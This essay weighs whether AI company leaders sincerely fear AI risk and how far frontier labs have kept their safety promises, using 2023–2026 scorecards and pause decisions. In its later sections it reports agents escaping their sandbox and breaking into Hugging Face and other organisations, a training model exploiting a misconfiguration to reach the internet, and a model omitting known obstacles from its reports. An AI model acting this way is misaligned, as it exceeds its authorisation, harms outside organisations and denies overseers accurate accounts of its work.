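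Early in the transcript, published in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei was more sceptical than that description suggests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, argued that developers had to build safety in from the start. Amodei asked why this should apply to the lowest levels of a system. He doubted that perceptual methods nobody could inspect would necessarily make an AI dangerous, though he could see how such an AI might misperceive the world and act unexpectedly. When Yudkowsky said that an error in a system's changes to itself could distort its future purpose, Amodei replied, "Right, clearly."

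MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript of the discussion, so single phrases in it are weak evidence. The discussion as a whole is good evidence that Amodei took the subject seriously when he had nothing to sell, but not that he already considered the danger as great as he does now.

By July 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. He told Wiblin he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity if its developers handled safety badly enough. He disagreed with people who thought this likely, and thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue. He also said he was not trying to slow AI progress, and that his work might even speed it up a little.

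In the same interview he said, "I've no interest in getting rich from AGI." This passes the test less well than his remarks about danger, because OpenAI had no shares to offer him and he was renouncing a fortune nobody had offered. He may have been honest about how he expected to feel. But how he behaves now that he has about $20 billion, including whether he keeps the pledge, will be better evidence of his interest in money than anything he said in 2017.

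Early statements are also evidence only of where someone started. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written late in 2024, traces how his tone changed. Shortly before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct, and in a 2024 essay the only drawback he specified was disruption to jobs. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay in autumn 2024, partly to answer his reputation as a pessimist. New evidence may have reassured both men. Obsolete suspects that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators did more to change their tone, and thinks the founders' words from a decade ago were probably closer to their real views.

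### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares when he quit and criticized the company. On 8 September 2026 Coxon, then 27, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions of dollars.

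Someone who wanted both the money and the attention could have waited until November and posted the same words. Coxon's resignation is therefore stronger evidence than those of researchers who left after years of work, presumably with their shares. Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 is similarly strong evidence because, by Alexander's account, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company even though refusing could have cost him $2 million.

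Coxon still had a financial interest, since he owned shares in OpenAI, and he gained attention from his post, which drew more than 115 million views. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure around it, but not fake, and that he objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

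His sacrifice is evidence of his own sincerity. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But he was never in charge of anything at Anthropic, and he is only a witness to the motives of those who were. His account deserves more attention because he gave up money to speak, whereas others earn money by speaking, but he can still be wrong about what other people think.

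Amodei has offered nothing so simple. The founders' pledge would be an enormous sacrifice if they carried it out, but it has cost them little as long as they can withdraw it. Anthropic has moved 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the IPO price, into a new public benefit fund, which is harder to take back than a pledge. But the founders own only about a tenth of the company, so other shareholders presumably bear most of the cost. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, a sacrifice to weigh alongside other developers' pauses in 2026.

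### Words that hurt the speaker

The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc quotes him as saying that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one.

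A company preparing to sell shares does not normally want its own expert to say that it cannot solve its most important problem, so Hubinger's admission is unusually credible. His remark that Anthropic was trying its best is less credible because it helps the company, though it is easier to believe from someone who has just made that admission.

The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing are weaker evidence than Hubinger's post, though they also look like an admission against interest. The section on risks is about 94 pages long and includes a warning that damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. US law punishes companies that hide important risks from investors, so even an insincere company has reason to include such warnings.

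Amodei's call for regulation is even harder to classify. He says he wants to slow AI's progress enough for safety to keep up, and his proposed rules would let a government stop Anthropic's own training runs. That seems to be against his interest, but his critics reply that the same rules would hurt his rivals more. If an assessment cost $50 million, it would take about 0.3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but a start-up might be unable to afford it. Whether he is speaking against his interest depends on which companies the law covers and how much compliance costs, and a short list of principles does not settle either.

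### What leaders say in private

In a post that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press but admit their fear in private. We would expect the opposite if the warnings were a performance for customers and investors. Similarly, an unnamed employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete that they had discussed the matter privately with "basically everyone relevant" and usually found the concern genuine.

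Both accounts come from people who chose what to pass on, and outsiders can't check either one. Emails and memos that a court or a reporter obtains, such as those from OpenAI's early years, are better evidence, because their writers did not expect the public to read them.

A simpler version of the test compares what a leader tells different public audiences. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's IPO filing mentions existential risk (human extinction or something as bad) only briefly. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, the company also tells investors that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps build better AI.

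Three weeks later Amodei promised the public that Anthropic would take as long as safety required. The promise and the filing are compatible if Anthropic would delay one unsafe model but keep its general pace. They would conflict in an emergency where the only safe course was to fall behind. A sincere leader in that position would at least tell investors and the public the same thing about what the company would do.

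### The case that the warnings are a sales pitch

When AI leaders warn that their own products could be catastrophic, many people suspect a trick. Alexander describes three versions of this suspicion. The first is that the warnings are hype, implying that a machine able to kill everyone must also be able to do office work. The second is that they are a distraction from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is that they are a means of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules for its own benefit. On this view, the warnings support the argument that if AI is too dangerous for most people to handle, perhaps only a few large companies should be allowed to build it.

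The broadcaster Erick Erickson makes the third charge in *The Resurgent Doomers*. He argues that Anthropic, racing towards an IPO and spending heavily on computing, wanted Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before Meta's freely available models caught up. Hot Air, a conservative website, adds that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from a safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. Congress could test that complaint by barring auditors who take money from any developer and seeing whether Anthropic objected.

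Alexander replies that all three stories are clearly false. He argues first that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on deep learning, issue similar warnings. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, is not worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Second, Alexander argues that leaders such as Amodei gave these warnings before they had companies. Third, he thinks such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

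Considerable evidence supports the third point. When Obsolete reviewed what the heads of the largest technology companies had said, Elon Musk was the only current head who had explicitly said that AI could end humanity. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has perhaps profited most from the boom, compared AI to a microwave oven. By one account, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to meet him in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. If fear were good for sales, these men would have had good reason to spread it.

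The warnings have not made the industry popular either. The Korea Times suggested that AI had arguably helped Democrats sceptical of data centres win big in the 2026 midterm elections, and Anthropic's filing lists organised opposition to data centres as a risk. A company running a campaign of fear would want its staff to talk about extinction, but Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their current staff from doing so, mostly through workplace culture.

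The distraction theory fits the evidence worst. Polling by David Shor, which Mowshowitz quotes, found that 64 per cent of voters thought AI likely to threaten humanity's survival and 80 per cent expected it to cause widespread job losses. Concern about extinction has evidently not stopped voters from worrying about jobs.

Narrower versions of the other two theories could still be true. Obsolete's review is evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but a single company that markets itself as careful might profit from fear even if Meta and Nvidia would not. Capture does not require insincerity. A leader may sincerely believe that AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, and also be pleased that his own would be allowed to build it. Alexander therefore has good evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger for commercial reasons, but this evidence cannot rule out that commercial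 interests affect which remedies Amodei prefers.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, drawing on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. He thinks technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else could understand, and did it so successfully that they now seem to believe it. On this view, a count of worried experts proves little, because the industry has already taught the public who counts as an expert. Ball thinks the dispute is about how people frame the question rather than about probabilities.

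Ball's history gets the order of events partly wrong, because some of the fear came before the companies. Ball himself notes that Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before most of these companies existed. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and his colleagues say they warned Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. But Ball is right that an insider's alarm can increase the insider's authority, and that journalists tend to assume that whoever builds a technology understands its effects on society.

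Neither side can settle how dangerous AI is by examining the people who talk about it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a danger may be real whether or not it is profitable to discuss. The same logic applies to Yudkowsky, who has his own position to defend after years of arguing that nobody should build superintelligence.

### Believing in the danger and wanting to do good

Ball and Alexander disagree about nearly everything else, but both think the leaders now mean what they say. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile article, also grants that most people who issue these warnings are sincere. It objects that they consider themselves the only responsible stewards and want to put their own network in charge. Someone can accept all of Alexander's evidence and still make that objection.

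Leaders' early warnings and private fears are much better evidence of what they believe about AI than of why they build it. Suppose two founders are both convinced that AGI will be the most powerful technology in history and could kill everyone, but one wants to keep it away from reckless people and the other wants to be the person who controls it. Both would have spoken about the danger in 2013, and both would sound frightened in private. This behavior is about equally likely under either motive, so by Bayes' rule it hardly changes the odds of which one a founder has. A belief in AI's power may even strengthen the second founder's motive, since it makes control more valuable.

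Politicians and investors who oppose Amodei often ask why anyone who believed the warnings would run an AI company. Coxon answered this in his post. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risk, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. A sincere person could reason this way, and so could an ambitious one who needed a reason to continue. The same person may be both. Coxon accepted that his colleagues were sincere but still called their gamble arrogant, because he thought a private company had no right to start it.

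### Honest people with a stake

Even a leader who believes in the danger and wants to do good has to judge when a model is safe enough and how much delay the company can accept. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how easily a stake in the outcome distorts that kind of judgement. They gave pairs of students the papers from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from the driver of a car. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. A judge had already told the experimenters what the award should be, and each student guessed the figure, with a cash bonus for coming close. The pair then had half an hour to settle. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, the judge's figure applied.

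All the pairs read the same papers, but half learned their roles before reading and half afterwards. Among pairs who knew their roles first, the motorcyclists' guesses were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers', and 28 per cent failed to settle. Among the other pairs, the gap was about $7,000 and only 6 per cent failed to settle. Accurate guesses earned money, so the students had no reason to pretend, and they seem to have believed that the evidence favoured them.

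In related experiments, telling students about the bias did not help, because they expected to find it in their opponents. Making them list the weaknesses of their own case cut the share of failed negotiations from about 35 per cent to 4 per cent.

Amodei formed his first views about AI risk as a biophysicist, like a student who reads the papers before learning which side he is on. He now holds about $20 billion in shares, and his company has promised to spend nearly $900 billion, mostly on computing, when he decides whether next month's model is safe enough. Most test results leave room for interpretation, and an honest person in his position could read them too favourably. The students argued over small sums for half an hour, so nobody can say how large the effect is in a chief executive. But his stake is much larger than theirs, and knowing about the bias would probably not protect him.

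Leaders can at least disclose their interests, and investors now know what Anthropic's founders own. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether such disclosure helps in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with advice from other students who could study the jars up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when they were high. The experimenters told only some of the estimators how their advisers earned their money.

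On average, advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50, those with a hidden conflict of interest about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The researchers thought that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate and led them to expect that estimators would discount the advice. The estimators did discount it, but not by enough. Their guesses were more than a dollar higher than those of students who didn't know about the conflict, and they earned less.

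A chief executive has a reputation to protect and critics who will check his words later. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment had neither, so disclosure may work better in public life than it did there. But readers would still have the estimators' problem. Someone who reads that Amodei's shares are worth $20 billion learns which way his advice might lean, but cannot tell how much to discount it without looking more closely at what he is advising on.

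## How far developers have kept their promises

A developer's record of keeping promises helps readers judge how far to trust its leaders' assurances. Since 2023, developers have made enough public promises for researchers to start scoring how well they keep them. Most of these promises are voluntary and no law enforces them, so a company that breaks one loses little except its reputation. A company's record is still better evidence than new assurances, as long as outsiders can tell what it did.

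### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises about AI to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that all 16 had kept their promises.

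They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and searched what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

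The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored 13 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
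| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model without its owner's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for protecting weights, while eleven companies earned none. The eleven include Palantir, a data-analysis company, which Wang and colleagues give zero in their text but full marks in their detailed table. Giving Palantir full marks would raise the average to 23 per cent, still the lowest of the eight commitments.

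The 92 per cent for marking audio and images is too high, because half the companies made no models that produce either and received the points anyway. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84 per cent. The four indicators for marking are worth 13 percentage points. Cohere, which builds language models for businesses, got four of its 13 points from them.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Apart from the promise to report publicly, the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of compliance. A company that guards its model weights well has a reason not to disclose how, because the details could help a thief. A zero can therefore mean that the company did nothing, that it acted in private, or that it published evidence where nobody found it.

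A point is also weak evidence of good conduct, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a step in the right direction even when a company's other behaviour contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without signing. All 16 published reports of their models' capabilities, but companies do that anyway when they have a model to sell. Suppose ten of the 16 already paid outsiders for reporting flaws before they signed, and an eleventh began afterwards. The score would be 69 per cent, but signing would have changed only one company's behaviour. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories scored higher because the commitments suited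 how they already worked. If so, the higher scores are partly due to the White House choosing companies that were already careful, and the commitments did less to change how those companies worked.

Some of the promises were also hard to break. Companies committed "generally" to advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying how much would be enough. Two people who had studied the text closely disagreed about almost a quarter of the scores, and the vague wording was a main cause. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any that existed then, so a signatory that never built one had promised very little. In September, the White House widened the scope to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

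Wang and colleagues propose that each promise specify what evidence would satisfy it, and that each company publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what it did. Anthropic already keeps a public page that lists its commitments and what it has done on each. The page is Anthropic's own account, but critics can at least check it line by line.

### The 2026 scorecard

Nobody has repeated the White House exercise in the same form with newer evidence. The closest recent equivalent is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C (down from a C+ six months earlier), Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Elon Musk's xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the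 French company Mistral failed.

The grades also cover things other than promises, such as test results and the treatment of whistleblowers, and they depend on each expert's judgement of what matters. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against building superintelligence under present conditions. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, even if it has broken no promise. Not answering the institute's survey also lowers a company's grade. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, and Mistral objected that the index did not suit a company whose models anyone can download and modify.

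The experts did check one set of promises directly, and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, describing the companies as "sprinting toward a cliff". Tegmark is a campaigner, but anyone can confirm the finding about the pledges by comparing the old policies with the new ones.

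All four had made a similar promise to governments in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. A company cannot release itself from this promise by editing its own policy. But the Seoul text lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a developer that wants to continue can change them and claim to have kept its word.

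The Seoul deadline was much easier to check. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published framework in mid-2026 and deferred entirely to government guidance. That may be a reasonable policy for a company in China, but Z.ai had committed to publishing a framework.

### Kept, broken or beyond checking

A developer keeps a promise if it does what it said by the time it said, and breaks one if it leaves the thing undone without withdrawing the promise. If it announces a change before acting against the promise, it has revised the promise with notice. People who relied on the old version can then object or make other plans, though they still don't get what the developer offered. A promise is too vague to test if fair-minded people who knew all the facts could still disagree about whether the developer kept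 it. A promise is impossible to verify if its wording is clear enough to test but outsiders can't see the facts or the wording itself.

| Promise | What happened | Company's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | None by mid-2026 | Follows government guidance, by the Future of Life Institute's description | Broken |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | Dropped in February 2026 | Pausing alone could put less careful developers ahead | Revised with notice |
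| Google: build no AI for weapons | Removed in February 2025 | Democracies should lead in AI and support national security | Revised with notice |
| Anthropic: do not push the frontier | Released leading models from 2024 | A priority at the time, never a commitment, according to some staff | Impossible to verify |
| OpenAI: work towards sharing risk information with governments | Delay in telling Australia of an agent's access to a Medicare portal | General review of its models' activity, with over 100 organisations informed | Too vague to test |
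| Anthropic: keep limits on military use | Refused the Pentagon unrestricted use | A human made the final decision in a disputed strike | Kept in the contract, impossible to verify in use |
| OpenAI: admit embedded outside evaluators | Announced some form of access | Matches Anthropic's offer | Kept at least in part |

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published plan for strengthening safeguards as its models become more capable. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a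 careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

This is a serious argument, and Anthropic published the new policy instead of quietly ignoring the old one. But the company also had competitors in 2023, and anyone who relied on the pledge could have assumed that it had taken them into account. The pledge was most valuable when rivals were close behind, because a developer with a long lead can easily wait without having promised to. The new policy keeps the pledge only for when Anthropic has such a lead.

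The change affects how much to trust Dario Amodei's later assurances. In November he promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident of safety. That is close to the pledge the company had dropped nine months earlier, but it is less precise because it names no threshold and lets Anthropic decide whether it is confident. Someone who trusted the 2023 pledge has reason to ask what would stop the company from revising this one.

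It can be reasonable to let companies revise such policies, because a rule written in 2023 may fit the models of 2026 badly, and a company that could never correct its promises would make fewer of them. But a developer that expects to rewrite a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome commits itself to very little. Anthropic could address this problem by requiring someone outside management, such as the independent trust that elects most of its directors, to approve any weakening of its policy.

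### The dispute over the frontier

Anthropic's founders said that safety research needed access to the most capable models, which meant building them. Some people who dealt with the company in its early years believed that it had also promised not to get ahead of everyone else. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got that impression from talking to Amodei. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that he understood from an October 2022 conversation with Amodei that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for someone else to go first.

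For a while Anthropic acted as if its policy were not to advance the state of the art. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to study it before offering it to the public. In March 2024, however, it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the best models available. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list by the campaign group ControlAI of what it considers broken promises, contrasts an assurance that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art with the launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic said "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

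According to one account of a later conversation, several Anthropic employees said that holding back had been a strategic priority, never an explicit commitment. The company's 2023 statements partly support them. It wrote of making every effort not to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but set no limit on how good a released model could be. But Moskovitz and Branwen were describing private conversations. Amodei may have said less than they understood him to say, changed his mind, or let people keep a helpful impression. Without a record of what he said, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

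The uncertainty reflects worse on the company, because investors and recruits make decisions based on such impressions and the company could easily have put its policy in writing. Even on the most charitable account, a private assurance from a developer is of little use to anyone who may later need to hold the developer to it.

### Weapons and a health portal

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google pledged not to pursue a list of AI uses, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Explaining the change on Google's blog, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together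 to support national security.

Their explanation is a better reason to work with armed forces than to drop every specific limit, since a company can help defend a country and still refuse to build certain weapons. The Future of Life Institute lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the developers that gradually abandoned earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic kept some limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Few other promises in the industry have visibly led a company to lose a customer. The limits were harder to check once the military was using the model. Journalists later pressed Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded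 that he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had kept the final decision. If the company cannot see how a customer uses its model, its promise about that use depends on the customer's honesty.

Another problem is that the White House commitment on sharing information asked companies only to "work toward" it and set no deadline. OpenAI delayed telling Australia that one of its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Under the commitment's wording, OpenAI could be months late in telling a government and still say truthfully that it was working toward sharing information.

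NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has been conducting a broad review of its models' activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A review on that scale could explain some late notices, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have warned each organisation as soon as it had good reason to suspect a problem. Airlines and banks in many countries must report certain incidents within a fixed number of hours or days, and a similar rule would make it clear when a developer had broken this promise.

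### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute observed that every developer's support for a pause depended on others stopping at the same time, and that none had committed to going first. By the end of August, OpenAI and Anthropic had each unilaterally stopped some of their work.

OpenAI's most important pauses came after its agents escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It says the cost and the delay to its research were great, but gives no figure.

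On 18 August OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July incident and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the company's safety policy. In acting on that evidence, OpenAI was also taking its written policy seriously. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls the pause the first time that OpenAI had paused aspects of development over safety.

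In September OpenAI again halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a model in training that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a misconfiguration and reached an outside chatbot. It resumed on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains these models without any internet access. OpenAI had used other AI agents to look for weaknesses in the services that still gave its models some connection, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service. On the day training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

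In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which was longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses.

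OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said it did so because the model was not as good as OpenAI wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

It is doubtful that the successor fixed the problem. According to OpenAI's own safety documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model performs much like the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Honest reporting to users was one of the two things OpenAI had wanted to improve. OpenAI may have judged that the new model was better overall, or that other safeguards made up for the weakness.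 Even so, its cancellation of one release would be more convincing evidence of a firm standard if the next release had clearly met it.

The cancellation probably also cost OpenAI less than two months of sales, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The company lost the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 would have earned over its predecessor, along with any business that went to rivals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the replacement as better at demanding work and cheaper to run.

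### How much credit an act earns after an incident

A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's website has strong selfish reasons to pause. It has to repair its systems, reassure customers and show regulators that it is in control. A leader who cared only about the company would probably pause too.

In the earlier example, a costly act that nothing had prompted raised a 50 per cent belief in a leader's sincerity to 86 per cent, and declining to act lowered it to 31 per cent. Suppose instead that there has been an incident, after which 95 of 100 sincere leaders and 70 of 100 insincere ones would pause. Seeing a pause then raises the belief to only 58 per cent, while seeing a refusal lowers it to 14 per cent. The figures are invented, but whenever an incident makes insincere leaders much more likely to act, acting becomes weaker evidence of sincerity and refusing becomes stronger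 evidence against it.

A pause after an incident is informative only if it goes beyond the repair that any company would have made. Suppose that 60 per cent of the sincere leaders who pause after an incident, and 15 per cent of the insincere ones, also stop work that the incident did not affect. Seeing a leader do that raises the probability that the leader is sincere from 58 to 84 per cent, almost as high as after an unprompted pause.

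By this standard, OpenAI's first response in July deserves little credit. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have carried on as before. The August pause deserves somewhat more credit, because one of the reasons OpenAI gave was a model that had not yet hurt anyone. In September, OpenAI found the problem itself and stopped other training and evaluation as well as the run in which the problem occurred. It then cut off internet access, a lasting restriction that may slow the training of agents meant to use the internet. The restriction will be better evidence the longer OpenAI keeps it after public attention has moved on.

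OpenAI's description of these acts deserves more caution than the acts themselves. The company called the August pause evidence that it was "pacing model development". Fortune points out that the phrase echoes a public letter in which safety experts had called for coordinated pacing between countries. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was important to build tools for "coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". Two weeks of urgent security work is much less than an agreed slowdown, and calling both "pacing" makes the security work sound like the start of such a slowdown.

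Companies deserve some credit for acting after the fact. An incident is often what tells a careful company that its safeguards have failed, and pausing before anyone knows of a fault is sure to delay work but may not prevent any harm. A careless company might have fixed the single flaw and restarted the next day. In July, OpenAI described an earlier and quieter case. A model built to work alone for very long periods had behaved in unwanted ways during limited use inside the company. OpenAI paused access, designed new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. OpenAI is the only source for this account, but catching a problem at that stage is what its safety policy is supposed to achieve.

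Companies' voluntary acts remain the most persuasive evidence. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. In April 2026 it also decided to give its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations because the model could find security flaws so well, although a restricted release also makes a product look powerful. Meta delayed its Muse agent without any publicly known incident beforehand, but Mark Zuckerberg said the delay also served Meta's interests, and outsiders cannot tell whether those interests decided the matter.

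### Promises now coming due

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this by early December. The value of the promise depends on details such as which systems the evaluators can see and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes.

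Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made a second promise on 29 September, when they signed a voluntary accord with Donald Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House body responsible for superintelligence has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anyone will be able to check in January whether each company has hired one. Finding out whether the auditors can make a company delay a model will take longer and will probably require a case in which they try.

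## What became of OpenAI's founding mission

OpenAI offers the best test among frontier developers of whether a mission survives commercial pressure. It wrote down its mission in 2015, before it had a product or investors, and a lawsuit has since made its founders' private correspondence public. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the federal court in Oakland, California, set out the undisputed facts in an order published on FindLaw as *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*.

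Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 because they had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. They agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would try to make it open source, and that the organisation would not exist for anyone's private gain. Safety was to be "a first-class requirement", and the foundation would own whatever it built.

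OpenAI's nonprofit status gave these aims some legal force. A nonprofit has no shareholders, the law ties its assets to its charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can take its directors to court if they use the assets for something else. Donors therefore did not have to rely only on the founders' good character. Musk gave about $38 million, a third of which paid the rent on OpenAI's offices.

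### The promise to stop competing

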